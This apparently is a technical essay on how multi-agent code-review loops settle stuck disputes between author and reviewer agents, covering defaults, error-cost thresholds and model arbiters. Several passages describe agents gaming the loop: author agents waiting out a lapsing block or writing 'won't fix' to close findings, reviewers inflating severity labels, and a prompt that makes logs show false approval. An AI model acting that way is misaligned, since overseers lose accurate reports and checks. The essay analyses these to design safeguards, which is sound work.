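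AG2 is a framework for building multi-agent systems, and the *Feedback Loop* example in its documentation shows how a default can arise without anyone choosing it. A drafter writes a paragraph, and a reviewer either sends back comments or calls an approval tool. If the reviewer approves, the loop ends with the recorded reason "approved". Otherwise it ends after ten turns, the limit set in this example, with the reason "max_iterations".

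At that point the example prints the conversation and the reason, without choosing a draft or asking a person to choose. The program that uses the result must do that, and the obvious choice is the drafter's last paragraph. A developer who writes the program this way may be thinking only about where to find the text, but it makes the author agent win every unresolved dispute. The common practice of returning the last output after a fixed number of rounds has the same effect.

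The reviewer's prompt in the example sets a second default by telling the reviewer to approve by the fourth round to save money. With that instruction, the payment reviewer would object to the missing retry three times and then approve the function, and the log would show an agreement that never took place. Ten turns allow four or five reviews, depending on whether the opening message counts as a turn, so the instruction takes effect before the cap does. It would be better to drop the instruction and let the cap end the loop, because the log would then show the true reason it stopped, "max_iterations".

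The sample conversation in the documentation shows another limit of approval. The reviewer is allowed to check only three rules, one of which is that the paragraph must end with a number, percentage or year. The drafter's second version ends by claiming that, according to surveys, bugs in distributed systems cost the median engineering team "upwards of 30%". It gives no source and does not say what the 30 per cent is a share of, but the reviewer approves it. In the terms of Gordon and colleagues, the figure was treated like an assumption and accepted because nobody questioned it.

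podcast-pipeline's *MVP-1 creator/reviewer loop*, from a small project that produces texts for podcasts, sends unresolved work to a person. The loop succeeds only if the reviewer's verdict is "ok" and the creator also reports that it is done. If it reaches its limit first, it records the outcome "needs_human" and the reason "iteration_limit", and it writes a selected text only on success. One detail works against the purpose. If the reviewer itself asks for a person, the loop records the request but carries on. A payment reviewer that saw in round one that only the provider's document could settle the matter would still have to use up the remaining rounds.

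The same project has a different default for the web address name, two versions of the title and a subtitle. Once the system has selected the text for one of these, neither agent can replace it, even if they agree. If the creator later submits something different, the software adds an error to the review and turns an "ok" into a request for changes. This strict form of keeping what was accepted before may suit a web address, since other pages may already link to it.

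A plugin listed on SkillsMP, a directory of add-ons for coding agents, uses a stop hook, which is a check that runs when an agent tries to finish. By default, the hook blocks the agent up to three times and then lets it finish. Users can change the limit or choose a mode that reminds the agent once and never blocks it.

| Software | When the limit applies | What happens then | Who loses an open dispute |
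|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 example | Ten turns | The loop closes with a reason, and the caller picks the text | The reviewer, if the caller takes the last draft |
| AG2 example, reviewer's prompt | Fourth round | The reviewer approves | The reviewer |
| podcast-pipeline | A set number of iterations | The work waits for a person | Whoever needs the work soon |
| podcast-pipeline, selected short texts | No limit | The selected text stands | Whoever wants a different text |
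| SkillsMP plugin | Three blocks | The agent may finish | The reviewer |

A lapsing block prevents an endless loop, and the author agent has to respond while the block lasts. But once the block limit is reached, the burden of proof shifts to the reviewer agent, whatever the two agents have argued. With a limit of three blocks, the payment author could submit the same function unchanged four times and release it on the fourth. The minimum safeguard is to record that the block lapsed and which finding was still open, so that nobody later thinks the reviewer agent withdrew it.

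### Cloudflare's written rules

Cloudflare has published the rules its internal review system uses to decide who wins, which is unusual. Its reviewer agents label each finding "critical" if it will cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it, "warning" if it is a measurable regression or a concrete risk, and "suggestion" if it is an improvement worth considering. The coordinator agent then removes duplicates, speculative findings, trivial complaints, false positives and findings that contradict the project's conventions. If it is unsure, it reads the source code. The decision depends on the findings that remain.

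| Findings that remain | Decision | Effect on the merge request |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only trivial suggestions | Approved | The system approves |
| Only suggestions | Approved with comments | The system approves |
| Some warnings, no risk to production | Approved with comments | The system approves |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Minor issues | The system withdraws any earlier approval of its own |
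| Any critical finding, or a risk to production safety | Significant concerns | The system blocks the merge |

Cloudflare says its review process is explicitly biased toward approval, so a single warning in an otherwise clean change does not stop it. For any issue below critical, the burden of proof is therefore on the reviewer agents, which must find several related warnings to get an approval withdrawn.

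Under these rules, the outcome of the payment dispute would depend on the severity label given to the missing retry. The most natural label is a warning, since losing a sale when the network fails is a concrete risk but not an outage. The function would then pass with a comment. If the coordinator judged that lost payments put production at risk, the same finding would block the function. The author and reviewer can still disagree about severity, but the reviewer's side alone decides it, which is a reason to define the labels precisely.

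The labels also concentrate the power to block in one reviewer. In Cloudflare's table of findings, the code quality reviewer produced 6,460 of the 7,425 critical findings, or 87 per cent. Critical findings made up 8.6 per cent of that reviewer's total. Cloudflare writes that the security reviewer had the highest share, at 4 per cent, but its own table contradicts this. An organisation copying these rules would want to know which of its reviewers is using the strongest label, and whether the label is justified.

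The people answering these findings are human developers, who push new code or reply in the comment thread. The system compares each new version with its earlier findings under the following rules:

- If the developer has fixed the finding, the system leaves it out of the new review and closes its thread.
- If the finding is still there, the reviewer must repeat it, even if nothing has changed, so that the thread stays open.
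- If the developer has marked the finding as resolved, the system accepts that unless the problem has become materially worse.
- If the developer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged", the system treats the finding as resolved.
- If the developer replies "I disagree", the coordinator reads the justification and either closes the thread or argues back.

The last two rules favor refusing over arguing. A developer who writes "won't fix" ends the matter at once, while one who explains a disagreement may get a rebuttal. The published rules make no exception for critical findings and don't limit how often the coordinator can argue back.

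This rule is reasonable when the reply comes from an employee who understands the system and is accountable for the result, but it would be a bad rule for an author agent. The payment author could write "won't fix" in round one, and the orchestrator would close the retry finding before anyone had discussed whether a retry was safe. In a loop between two agents, only people should be able to reply "won't fix", and an author agent's refusal should count as a contested finding. The loop should record a person's "won't fix" as a dismissal, because the code still has whatever fault the reviewer saw.

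Cloudflare also lets a human reviewer override the agents by commenting "break glass", which makes the system approve the change regardless of what they found. The system checks for the comment before the review starts, so the override works even when a model provider is down, and logs each use. In the 30 days to April 9, 2026, engineers used the override 288 times, on 0.6 per cent of merge requests.

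That figure is good evidence that the system rarely prevented an urgent release, but weaker evidence that its blocks were correct. The system seldom blocks, and a developer who thinks a finding is wrong can reply "won't fix" without needing the override. Some overrides may also have been for urgent fixes or outages rather than disputes. The share of blocking findings that ended in an override or a "won't fix" reply would be more useful, but Cloudflare does not report it.

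### Findings that only advise

An Anthropic course on software development with its models describes a setup in which the reviewer agent's findings neither approve nor block a change. Instead, a repository rule requires approval from a code owner, a named person responsible for that part of the code. Teams that want findings to block a change can have their own software read the number of findings at each severity and stop the merge.

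When the reviewer agent's findings are only advisory, the repository's approval setting determines the default outcome. If the repository requires a person's approval, the work waits, and whoever wants it released has to satisfy that person. If it requires none, the author agent's draft goes through regardless of what the reviewer agent found. The burden of proof can therefore fall on either side, depending on a setting that neither agent controls.

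Anthropic warns that a plain count of required approvals is not enough to ensure human approval, because GitHub can count a bot's approving review. A reviewer agent's approval could then replace the human one. Anthropic recommends giving every file path a human owner, turning off the option to bypass the approval rule, and keeping the owners' credentials away from agents.

It also recommends cancelling approvals whenever new code arrives. In the payment case, a code owner might read both agents' arguments and approve the function because it has no retry. Without this rule, the author agent could later give in to the reviewer agent, add the retry and release it under the existing approval.

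## Choosing the default from error costs and from how the agents behave

Every default decides disputes that nobody has examined, so it will sometimes dismiss a correct objection or uphold a mistaken one. These errors rarely do equal harm. A designer can therefore choose a default by asking how often each error would happen and how much harm it would do.

### The threshold formula

Let *p* be the probability that the reviewer agent's objection in a stuck dispute is right. Let *M* be the cost of dismissing a valid objection and *W* the cost of upholding a wrong one. Dismissing stuck objections costs *pM* per dispute on average, and upholding them costs (1 − *p*)*W*, so upholding costs less on average when *p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*).

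In the payment case, suppose that omitting a safe retry costs the shop $100 in lost sales, while adding an unsafe one costs $900 in refunds, complaints and lost customers. The threshold is 900/(900 + 100), or 0.9, so the orchestrator should order the retry only if more than nine in ten stuck objections of this kind are right.

In a constructed security example with the costs reversed, the reviewer agent reports that the shop's order page lets one customer read another's address. Ignoring a real leak costs $900, and adding an unnecessary access check costs $100. The threshold falls to 0.1, so the objection should stand if it has more than a 10% chance of being right.

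Both costs should cover everything that happens until someone corrects the mistake. For an unsafe retry, *W* depends on how many double charges occur while the code runs. If upholding an objection means that the orchestrator refuses the whole function instead of ordering a retry, the shop loses its card payments in the meantime when the objection is wrong, and $900 is probably too low.

OpenAI uses a similar calculation to decide which findings its code reviewer should raise. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the expected saving from a correct finding should exceed the cost of a person checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. If checking costs *V*, the finding needs a chance of at least (*V* + *W*)/(*M* + *W*) of being correct. With *V* at $10, the thresholds in the two examples rise only slightly, to 0.91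 and 0.11. But OpenAI's test applies before the author agent has answered, and the chance that a finding is right changes once the author agent has read and refused it.

### Why the reviewer's accuracy is the wrong number

Suppose a reviewer agent raises 100 objections and 60 are right. The author agent concedes 90 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. That leaves 6 right and 28 wrong objections in dispute, so only 18 per cent of the stuck objections are right. A designer who used the reviewer's overall accuracy of 60 per cent as *p* would overestimate it more than threefold.

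In general, let *a* be the share of all objections that are right, *r* the share of right objections that the author agent concedes, and *f* the share of wrong objections that it concedes. Then *p* = *a*(1 − *r*) / [*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)]. If the author concedes right and wrong objections equally often, *p* equals *a*. The better the author is at recognising valid criticism, the lower *p* is.

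The table applies the formula to three invented author agents, each facing the same 100 objections. The dollar figures count every mistake, including cases where the author agent conceded a wrong objection before any default applied.

| Author concedes (right / wrong objections) | Stuck disputes | Share of those where the objection is right | Retry costs: dismiss / uphold | Security costs: dismiss / uphold |
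|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 30% | 34 | 18% | $11,400 / $36,000 | $6,600 / $4,000 |
| 95% / 90% | 7 | 43% | $32,700 / $36,000 | $6,300 / $4,000 |
| 50% / 30% | 58 | 52% | $13,800 / $36,000 | $28,200 / $4,000 |

The two examples need opposite defaults in every row. At 18 per cent, dismissing a stuck retry objection costs about $18 on average and upholding it costs about $741. For the security finding, dismissing costs about $159 and upholding costs about $82.

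Upholding costs the same in each row because all 40 wrong objections take effect whether or not the author agent concedes them. In the middle row, no default can change much because the author agent concedes 36 wrong objections and leaves only seven disputes for the default to decide. Those 36 concessions account for $32,400 of the $32,700.

Rough estimates of *M* and *W* are often good enough. With the first author agent, upholding is the better default only if *M* is more than 4.7 times *W*. In the retry example *M* is a ninth of *W*, so the designer's ratio would have to be wrong by a factor of 42 to change the default. In the security example, an error of a factor of two would change it.

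### What measurements exist

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, measured how agents respond to valid and mistaken criticism. The critics were simulated users, not reviewer agents. Five Gemini models each received 20 finished reports and calculations, 15 correct and 5 flawed. The agents broke 41 of 75 correct drafts (54.7 per cent) after mistaken criticism and repaired 24 of 25 flawed ones (96 per cent) after valid criticism.

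If 60 per cent of objections were right, those rates would leave about 21 disputes in 100 stuck, and the objection would be right in 12 per cent of those (*p*). But this estimate depends on a single draft that the agents failed to repair. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for one failure in 25 is 0.1 to 20 per cent, so *p* could be between almost zero and about 40 per cent. The retry default stays the same across that range, but the security default changes.

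The rates also differed between models. On these drafts, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave way to every mistaken criticism and Gemini 4.0 Argon gave way to none. A team therefore has to measure this rate for its own author agent, and measure it again after changing the model.

Bui's main experiment suggests that improving the author agent can matter more than choosing the default. Before reading any criticism, the agent privately recorded its main claims, the evidence for each and its confidence. With that record to consult, it broke 12 per cent of the correct drafts and repaired 92 per cent of the flawed ones. When it wrote the same kind of record after reading the criticism, it broke 45.3 per cent of the correct drafts.

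At 60 per cent accuracy, with the earlier record, *p* would stay at about 12 per cent, but the number of stuck disputes would nearly double, to 40 in 100. With retry costs included and a default that dismisses the objection, the total cost would fall from about $19,900 to $4,800 per 100 objections. So a rise in stuck disputes can mean that the author agent has stopped giving in to bad advice.

Telling the agent to stand firm is a cruder remedy. In a small test on unfinished code, Gemini 3.5 Flash with such instructions left the code unchanged after 54 to 70 per cent of valid bug reports. An author agent told to stand firm would also refuse many valid objections, which raises *p* and weakens the case for dismissing the objections it refuses.

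The reviewer's accuracy also needs measuring, and it can be poor even with current models. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models whether finished code was correct, without revealing who had written it, and the models were right 53 per cent of the time. If a reviewer cannot tell good work from bad, it objects to both equally often, so the share of its objections that are right equals the share of the work that is faulty.

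The ten coding agents in that study completed between 66 and 84 per cent of individual requests, so a reviewer that could not tell good work from bad would be right in 16 to 34 per cent of its objections. If 25 per cent of objections were right, the author agent in the first row of the table would leave 55 disputes stuck, and the objection would be right in under 5 per cent of them. The default should then favour the author even when the objection is the security finding. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for an objection that cites a line of code or a failing test, because Cuadron and Gupta asked for a verdict on a whole piece of work.

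Deciding which objections were "right" is harder than these sums imply. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of how developers respond to review comments written by agents, the most common reason for not adopting a comment was that the developer had made the design choice on purpose. Core developers made 81 of those 112 refusals. Incorrect suggestions came second.

A reviewer who objects to a deliberate choice can describe the code accurately and still ask for the wrong change. The payment reviewer is correct that the call has no retry, but the author agent left it out on purpose. In the formula, an objection counts as right only if the change would improve the project.

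### Two choices at OpenAI

In April 2026, Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI described an author–reviewer loop that went wrong in the way the middle row of the table suggests. He was discussing an internal product that his team built with no human-written code, on the Latent Space podcast episode *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*. One instance of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote each change, and a review agent commented on each new version. The author agent had to acknowledge and answer every comment.

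At first, Lopopolo said, the author agent was "willing to be bullied" by the reviewer, and changes could fail to converge. The team then told reviewers to lean towards merging and to leave out findings below a cut-off on a priority scale, whose top level was for problems that would wreck the codebase. It also told the author agent that it could push back on a comment or defer it. Lopopolo's example of a comment to defer was one that would double the size of a change and belonged in the backlog.

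These changes lead the reviewers to raise fewer doubtful objections and the author agent to accept fewer wrong ones. Like Cloudflare's bias towards approval, the instruction to lean towards merging puts the burden of proof on the reviewer.

This is one engineer's testimony. Lopopolo gave no figures for how often the loop had failed to converge, how often it still failed afterwards, or how many valid objections the author agent has since refused. Mistakes were also less risky than usual in this project because it started from an empty repository and a person approved a basic test of the application before each distribution. He said nobody should assume the approach applies generally.

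In *Harness engineering*, a post on OpenAI's website, Lopopolo (2026) gives the economic reason for merging quickly. The repository had few checks that could block a change, because agents produced far more code than people could attend to, and in such a system "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". In the formula, *M* is small because an agent can repair a missed fault soon after the merge, while *W* includes the cost of delay. He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible where throughput is low. Even at high throughput, the policy would be a poor fit for a fault such as a double charge, because repairing the code does not refund the customer.

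OpenAI's general-purpose code reviewer also favours the author, but it does so by limiting false findings. Trębacz and colleagues accepted slightly lower recall (the share of real faults that the reviewer finds) in return for higher precision (the share of its findings that are correct), because people stop using a noisy tool. The reviewer commented on 36 per cent of the changes written entirely by Codex in the cloud, and 46 per cent of those comments led to a change in the code, compared with 53 per cent of its comments on changes written by people.

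The 46 per cent measures how often authors conceded, so it cannot stand in for *p* or even for accuracy. Some authors accept bad advice, and some of the 54 per cent of comments that led to no change may have been right. Trębacz and colleagues do not report how many of those comments were right, which a designer would need to know.

They made the opposite choice for the automated checks that grade a model's code during training, where they accept over-sensitivity in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. A false alarm in training presumably takes up none of an engineer's time, so *W* is lower.

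A more precise reviewer also weakens the case for dismissing by default. If 80 per cent of objections are right instead of 60, and the author agent still concedes 90 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, *p* doubles from 18 to 36 per cent. When *M* is twice *W*, the threshold is one third, so upholding becomes the better default. A team that tunes its reviewer for precision but keeps a default chosen for a noisier one is correcting for false alarms twice.

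### When the agents know the default

The formula treats the agents' behaviour as fixed, but agents may behave differently if they know the default. If the payment author knows that its latest draft will go through after three rounds, it can wait, and it gains nothing by conceding, looking for the provider's documentation or suggesting a compromise. Its concession rate on correct objections might fall from 90 to 50 per cent, and 52 per cent of the stuck objections would then be correct.

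A default that upholds objections can similarly encourage a reviewer agent to raise doubtful ones. Suppose the security reviewer learns that its findings always stand, and the share that are right falls from 60 to 40 per cent. With the same author agent, *p* drops from 18 per cent to just under 9, below the security threshold of 0.1, so upholding objections is no longer the right default.

#### The agenda-setter model

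*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses how a fallback shapes what people will accept. An "agenda setter", such as a school superintendent, wants the largest budget that can pass and proposes a budget, which voters accept or reject in a single vote. If they reject it, a fallback fixed by law takes effect, such as no spending or last year's budget.

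A voter accepts any proposal that is at least as good as the fallback, so a worse fallback makes voters accept more extreme proposals. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) restates a version of the model in which a voter's loss is the square of the distance from their ideal. If a voter's ideal school budget is $10 million and rejection means no schools, the voter will accept anything up to $20 million. If rejection means last year's $8 million, the voter will accept no more than $12 million.

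Romer and Rosenthal showed that most voters may be better off when the setter can levy some tax without their approval, because the spending this guarantees improves the fallback and weakens the setter's threat.

Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, later tested the effect of the fallback in Oregon school districts. Before 1987, the fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in dollars. The researchers found that it sharply limited the setter's ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by using the fallback as a threat.

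In the payment loop, the author agent resembles the setter because it writes every draft. Suppose the reviewer agent can refuse a draft and cares only about lost sales. The model then gives these predictions:

| What happens if the reviewer agent refuses | What it should accept |
|---|---|
| The shop has no payment function | A draft without a retry, since no function loses every sale |
| An older function with a retry stays in use | Only a draft that saves at least as many sales |
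| The author's latest draft goes through anyway | Its refusal has no effect |

In the top row, a reviewer agent that finds the fallback worse than the draft should give way, even though holding the work seems to favour the reviewer. The comparison is limited because the model allows one vote with no argument and assumes that everyone knows what everyone else wants. A reviewer agent whose checklist demands retries might refuse in every row.

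#### How language-model agents respond to fallbacks and deadlines

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested agents in a game close to the agenda-setter model. Three representatives, all played by the same model, each had to get the best result for their own group. One asked for a plan, another made the only offer, and all three voted. A single "no" vote gave every group its fallback payoff.

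The voters behaved much as the theory predicts. In the final 60 games with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, each played in two versions, they passed all 37 offers that benefited everyone. The representative whose group would lose vetoed each of the other 83 offers.

The proposers did much worse. In one game the fallback gave 41, 42 and 42 points, and a representative asked for a plan that would give 51, 58 and 60. The proposer offered 77, 33 and 71 instead, lost the vote and received 41. When proposers got an ordinary reminder that the offer needed three votes, only 6 of 60 games ended in a mutually beneficial agreement. When they also saw how many groups would gain under each plan, 31 games did.

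The payment author may similarly fail to offer a compromise that both sides could accept, such as retrying with a unique key only after someone confirms that the provider recognises the key. The orchestrator could list the options in the log and mark which agent's stated requirements each one meets. This might help in a review loop, but that is a guess from Ali's result, since a review dispute has no payoff table.

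Veto rights also changed the outcomes in Ali's separate study with GPT-4.1. In games with conflicting interests, majority voting passed 15 of 24 offers, all at one group's expense. Unanimity passed only two, and both benefited everyone.

Agents also respond to deadlines, provided they can see them. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job contract, and either agent could walk away and take an outside option. Pairs of GPT-5.1 agents agreed in 98 to 100 per cent of runs with a limit of five to nine turns, in 4 per cent with a time limit stated once at the start, and in 32 per cent with the remaining time shown at every turn.

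A cap counted in rounds is therefore more likely to affect an agent's behaviour than a clock it cannot see. High agreement under a known cap is not always good, though, because a reviewer agent can also reach agreement by giving up a valid objection in the last round. The effect varies by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, almost never reached a deal under a time limit, with or without a countdown.

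An agent that keeps repeating itself may not be waiting for the default. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that most deadlocks in its simulated sales came from agents fixated on continuing the negotiation. Buyer agents often kept pressing for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum. If a payment reviewer demands the retry in every round because it is similarly fixated, hiding the default from it will not change its behavior.

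A designer would want to know the effect of a default that favours one agent's work over the other's objection, but none of these experiments varies such a default or tests an author–reviewer loop. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), for example, the agents bargain over supply contracts for up to ten rounds, and both earn nothing if they fail to agree. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) includes negotiations in which no price suits both sides, which is closer to a review dispute that can't be resolved, but the agents are still bargaining over a price. The prediction that a favoured author agent will wait remains untested.

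#### Limiting the advantage of waiting

An agent has less reason to do the work if the default favours it anyway. *MABPD* (2026) describes a debate system for detecting biased text that deliberately builds a burden of proof into its scoring. A claim that the text is biased gets no weight without evidence, while an unsupported claim that it is neutral keeps a weight of 0.6. The justification is that a thorough search that finds no bias is informative. But an agent that did not search gets the same 0.6, so an agent that knew the weights could skip the search.

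An orchestrator can name evidence that would reverse the default, and it can also require effort from the agent the default favours. The payment author would then win by default only if it had answered the reviewer's latest evidence and recorded what it checked.

Another option is to tell the agents the round limit but not the default, which stays in the orchestrator's settings. This helps only if the agents cannot read those settings or infer the default from the record of earlier disputes. A team can look for an effect by comparing how often agents concede when they know the default and when they do not.

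### One default or several

A single default is simple enough for everyone to state, and no agent can change it by relabelling a finding. It also needs less data, because a team must estimate *p* only once. Lopopolo's team appears to have used something close to a single default, generally leaning towards merging but with a priority cut-off.

A single default ignores costs. Suppose half of the stuck disputes resemble the retry and half resemble the security finding, with *p* at 18 per cent for both. Dismissing every objection costs an average of $88 per dispute, upholding every objection costs $412, and matching the default to the type of finding costs $50.

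The saving of $38 per dispute depends on accurate labels. If the labels are wrong equally often in both directions, the varied default loses its advantage over plain dismissal once about 10 per cent of them are wrong. Treating a retry objection as a security finding costs about $724 extra, while treating a security finding as an ordinary one costs about $76, so a varied default should make the security label hard to get.

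Severity labels are therefore a poor basis for varying the default when the reviewer agent assigns them itself. If the agent is told that critical findings stand, it has an incentive to label its findings critical. One of Cloudflare's reviewers already produced most of the critical findings even when there was no dispute to win.

Severity labels have another weakness, even when an impartial party assigns them. They usually describe *M*, the harm that follows if the objection is right and nobody acts, and leave out *W*. A rule that upheld every serious objection in a sensitive file would require the payment retry, because payments are sensitive, and expose customers to the more harmful mistake.

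The cost assigned to each kind of error also has to change when the agents' positions change. Suppose the author agent adds the retry and the reviewer agent objects that it could charge a customer twice. The possible harms are the same as before, but dismissing a valid objection now costs $900 and upholding a wrong one costs $100. The threshold moves from 0.9 to 0.1 only because the retry is now in the draft.

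A reasonable compromise is for the designer to set one general default and write a few exceptions in advance. Each exception names a harm and the state of the work that avoids it. The shop might dismiss unresolved objections by default and record them for later, with two exceptions. No page may show one customer's data to another, and no code may repeat a charge until someone has confirmed that the provider recognises duplicates. The second exception keeps the retry out of the function whether the reviewer agent asks for it or objects to it.

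A list of exceptions will miss harms the designer did not foresee, and two exceptions can conflict. It is still easier to check than a severity label chosen during the dispute, because a person can read the list before any agent has a reason to argue about it.

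## Sending the dispute to another model or to a person

A default settles a stuck dispute without anyone looking into it. The orchestrator can instead have an arbiter examine the question, although the arbiter may also get it wrong. The arbiter can be a software check, a third model, a panel of models or a person, in rough order of increasing cost.

### A check that software can run

The payment dispute depends on how the provider handles a repeated request. If the provider offers a test environment, the orchestrator could send the same charge request there twice with the same key and count the charges. One charge would support the reviewer agent, and two would support the author agent. The shop could reuse the result in later disputes about that provider.

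In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a reviewer changes code that it can't run. One model wrote a solution to each of 116 programming problems, and a second model read it and returned a final version. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's drafts and broke 5. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's drafts and broke 13, lowering the share of correct programs from 91.4 to 82.8 per cent.

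Running the benchmark's hidden tests on both versions and keeping whichever passed would have given 109 correct programs (94 per cent) in either pairing, more than any arrangement in the study achieved. This is a best case, because those tests also define correctness, and a project's own tests usually cover less.

A check can't determine whether ten seconds is too long to wait, or how many lost sales justify the risk of one double charge. The agents may also disagree about what a result means. Before running the check, the orchestrator should ask each agent which result would change its position. If either can't name one, the dispute is probably about something the check doesn't measure.

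### A third model

A third model can settle a dispute more accurately than a vote. In *Debate, Not Voting* (2026), three programs converted drawings of molecules into chemical structures, and each got between 42.4 and 46.0 per cent right. Requiring two of the three to agree was no more accurate than using the best program alone. Claude Opus 4.8, arbitrating between them, was 9.2 percentage points more accurate than a plurality vote. It roughly matched a hypothetical judge that picks the right answer whenever one of the programs has it, but it was still wrong about 38 per cent of the time.

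Many review disputes are about standards and, unlike the reading of a molecule drawing, may not have one correct answer. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a group of model judges and a human grader disagreed on 121 of 1,000 proofs. GPT-5.5, a stronger model than any of the judges, regraded 40 of them without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the human on 22 and with the judges on 18. Some of these cases depended on whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. In *Theoria* (2026), four model judges considered nine answers that conflicted with a benchmark's answer key, and six remained ambiguous. Whether a lost sale is serious enough to block a release is also a question of standards, so a stronger model's answer is just another opinion.

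Models also differ in how readily they approve work. When Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review finished code, seven accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong programs, while the other three rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones. Given a correct and a wrong program by the same author for the same request, the models told them apart in only 4 to 19 per cent of pairs. An arbiter asked whether the author agent's work is acceptable would therefore tend to favour one side, depending on the model, so choosing the arbiter would amount to choosing another default. Asking the arbiter only about the disputed finding is probably safer, though the experiment did not test that. A team can check an arbiter for bias by giving it old disputes with known answers, half won by the author and half by the reviewer.

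An arbiter's instructions can determine its ruling before it reads the arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), some model judges started with a sound view of the subject and others with a mistaken one. After watching a debate, 98.8 per cent of the first group and 32.6 per cent of the second gave the right answer, a gap of 66.2 points, compared with 27 to 32 points between the equivalent groups of human judges. An arbiter that receives the reliability checklist but not the ban on double charges would start out favouring the reviewer agent.

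A model arbiter needs a ranking of the shop's rules as well as the rules themselves. Without one, it will often choose which rule wins. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) examines how models respond to conflicting instructions of equal authority. In one scoring of the responses, 47 per cent let one instruction win, 29 per cent compromised, 22 per cent kept the two apart and 2 per cent refused.

An orchestrator that passes a case to a person only when the model arbiter is unsure may miss wrong rulings. In the debate experiment, the models' confidence stayed high whether or not they were right, while human confidence rose with accuracy. A more useful signal is whether the ruling changes when the orchestrator presents the two positions in the opposite order. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four open families compared pairs of answers, and 55.4 per cent of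 the verdicts flipped with the order. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be steadier. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that GPT-4o judged more reliably when given both sides than when given one persuader's case, but the order of the speakers still affected its verdict. Asking twice takes little compute, and if the answers differ, the orchestrator should record that the arbiter has not ruled.

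### Whether a model favours its own product

If the arbiter and one of the agents run on the same model, the arbiter may recognise that agent's style of argument and prefer it. Awuni and colleagues tested this by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. An answer received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge from the same model family than from other judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did.

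Not every model favours its own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this bias in the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hardly at all in weaker Claude models, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), Claude Fable 5 settled 311 cases that three models had labelled differently or flagged as uncertain. Its rulings overlapped least with the labels from the other Anthropic model (0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.81 for OpenAI's and 0.77 for Google's). This is weak evidence that Claude Fable 5 was fair, because the other Anthropic model may have labelled worse, and Claude Fable 5 could still have agreed with it more than its labels deserved.

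*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) does not claim that reviewers favour their own code. *AI Reviews AI*, a post on Daniel Vaughan's website based on that study, makes the claim in a heading and presents 248,641 GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes) as a much larger body of evidence for bias.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for evidence that AI products had written or reviewed changes. They accepted a product's characteristic text or, for some products, an account that its vendor controls. They discarded 38 per cent of the candidates, nearly all because the only evidence was a branch name, which any user can choose. Of the remaining 2.83 million agent-written pull requests, 248,641 (8.8 per cent) had at least one AI review. The product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it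 in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with 4,773 pull requests in both groups.

They then compared the average number of comments per pull request for the four reviewers with enough data in both groups.

| Reviewer | Its own product's work | Other products' work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 | +64% |
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 | +58% |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 | +65% |
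| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 | −2% |

More comments on a product's own work are hard to read as favouritism, since a reviewer might comment more because it is stricter, because the changes are larger, or because it raises more false alarms. The differences also came mostly from a minority of pull requests with very many comments, and typical pull requests differed little. The post also suggests that Codex leaves fewer comments on its own work than an outside reviewer would, but in the study Codex commented about equally on its own work and on other work.

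Selvanayagam and Ghaleb warn against treating the gaps as causal, since the two groups differ in change size, programming language and project. They also compare products, and two products may run on the same model. Their study is good evidence that same-product review is common, but it doesn't record which comments were correct, so it can't show whether a reviewer overlooks faults in code its own product wrote. The case for an arbiter from another company rests on the smaller experiments, which found a modest bias that would matter mainly in close disputes.

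### A panel of models

An odd number of models can vote on the dispute. A larger panel would be more reliable if each model were right more often than not and erred independently, but models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, including those from different companies.

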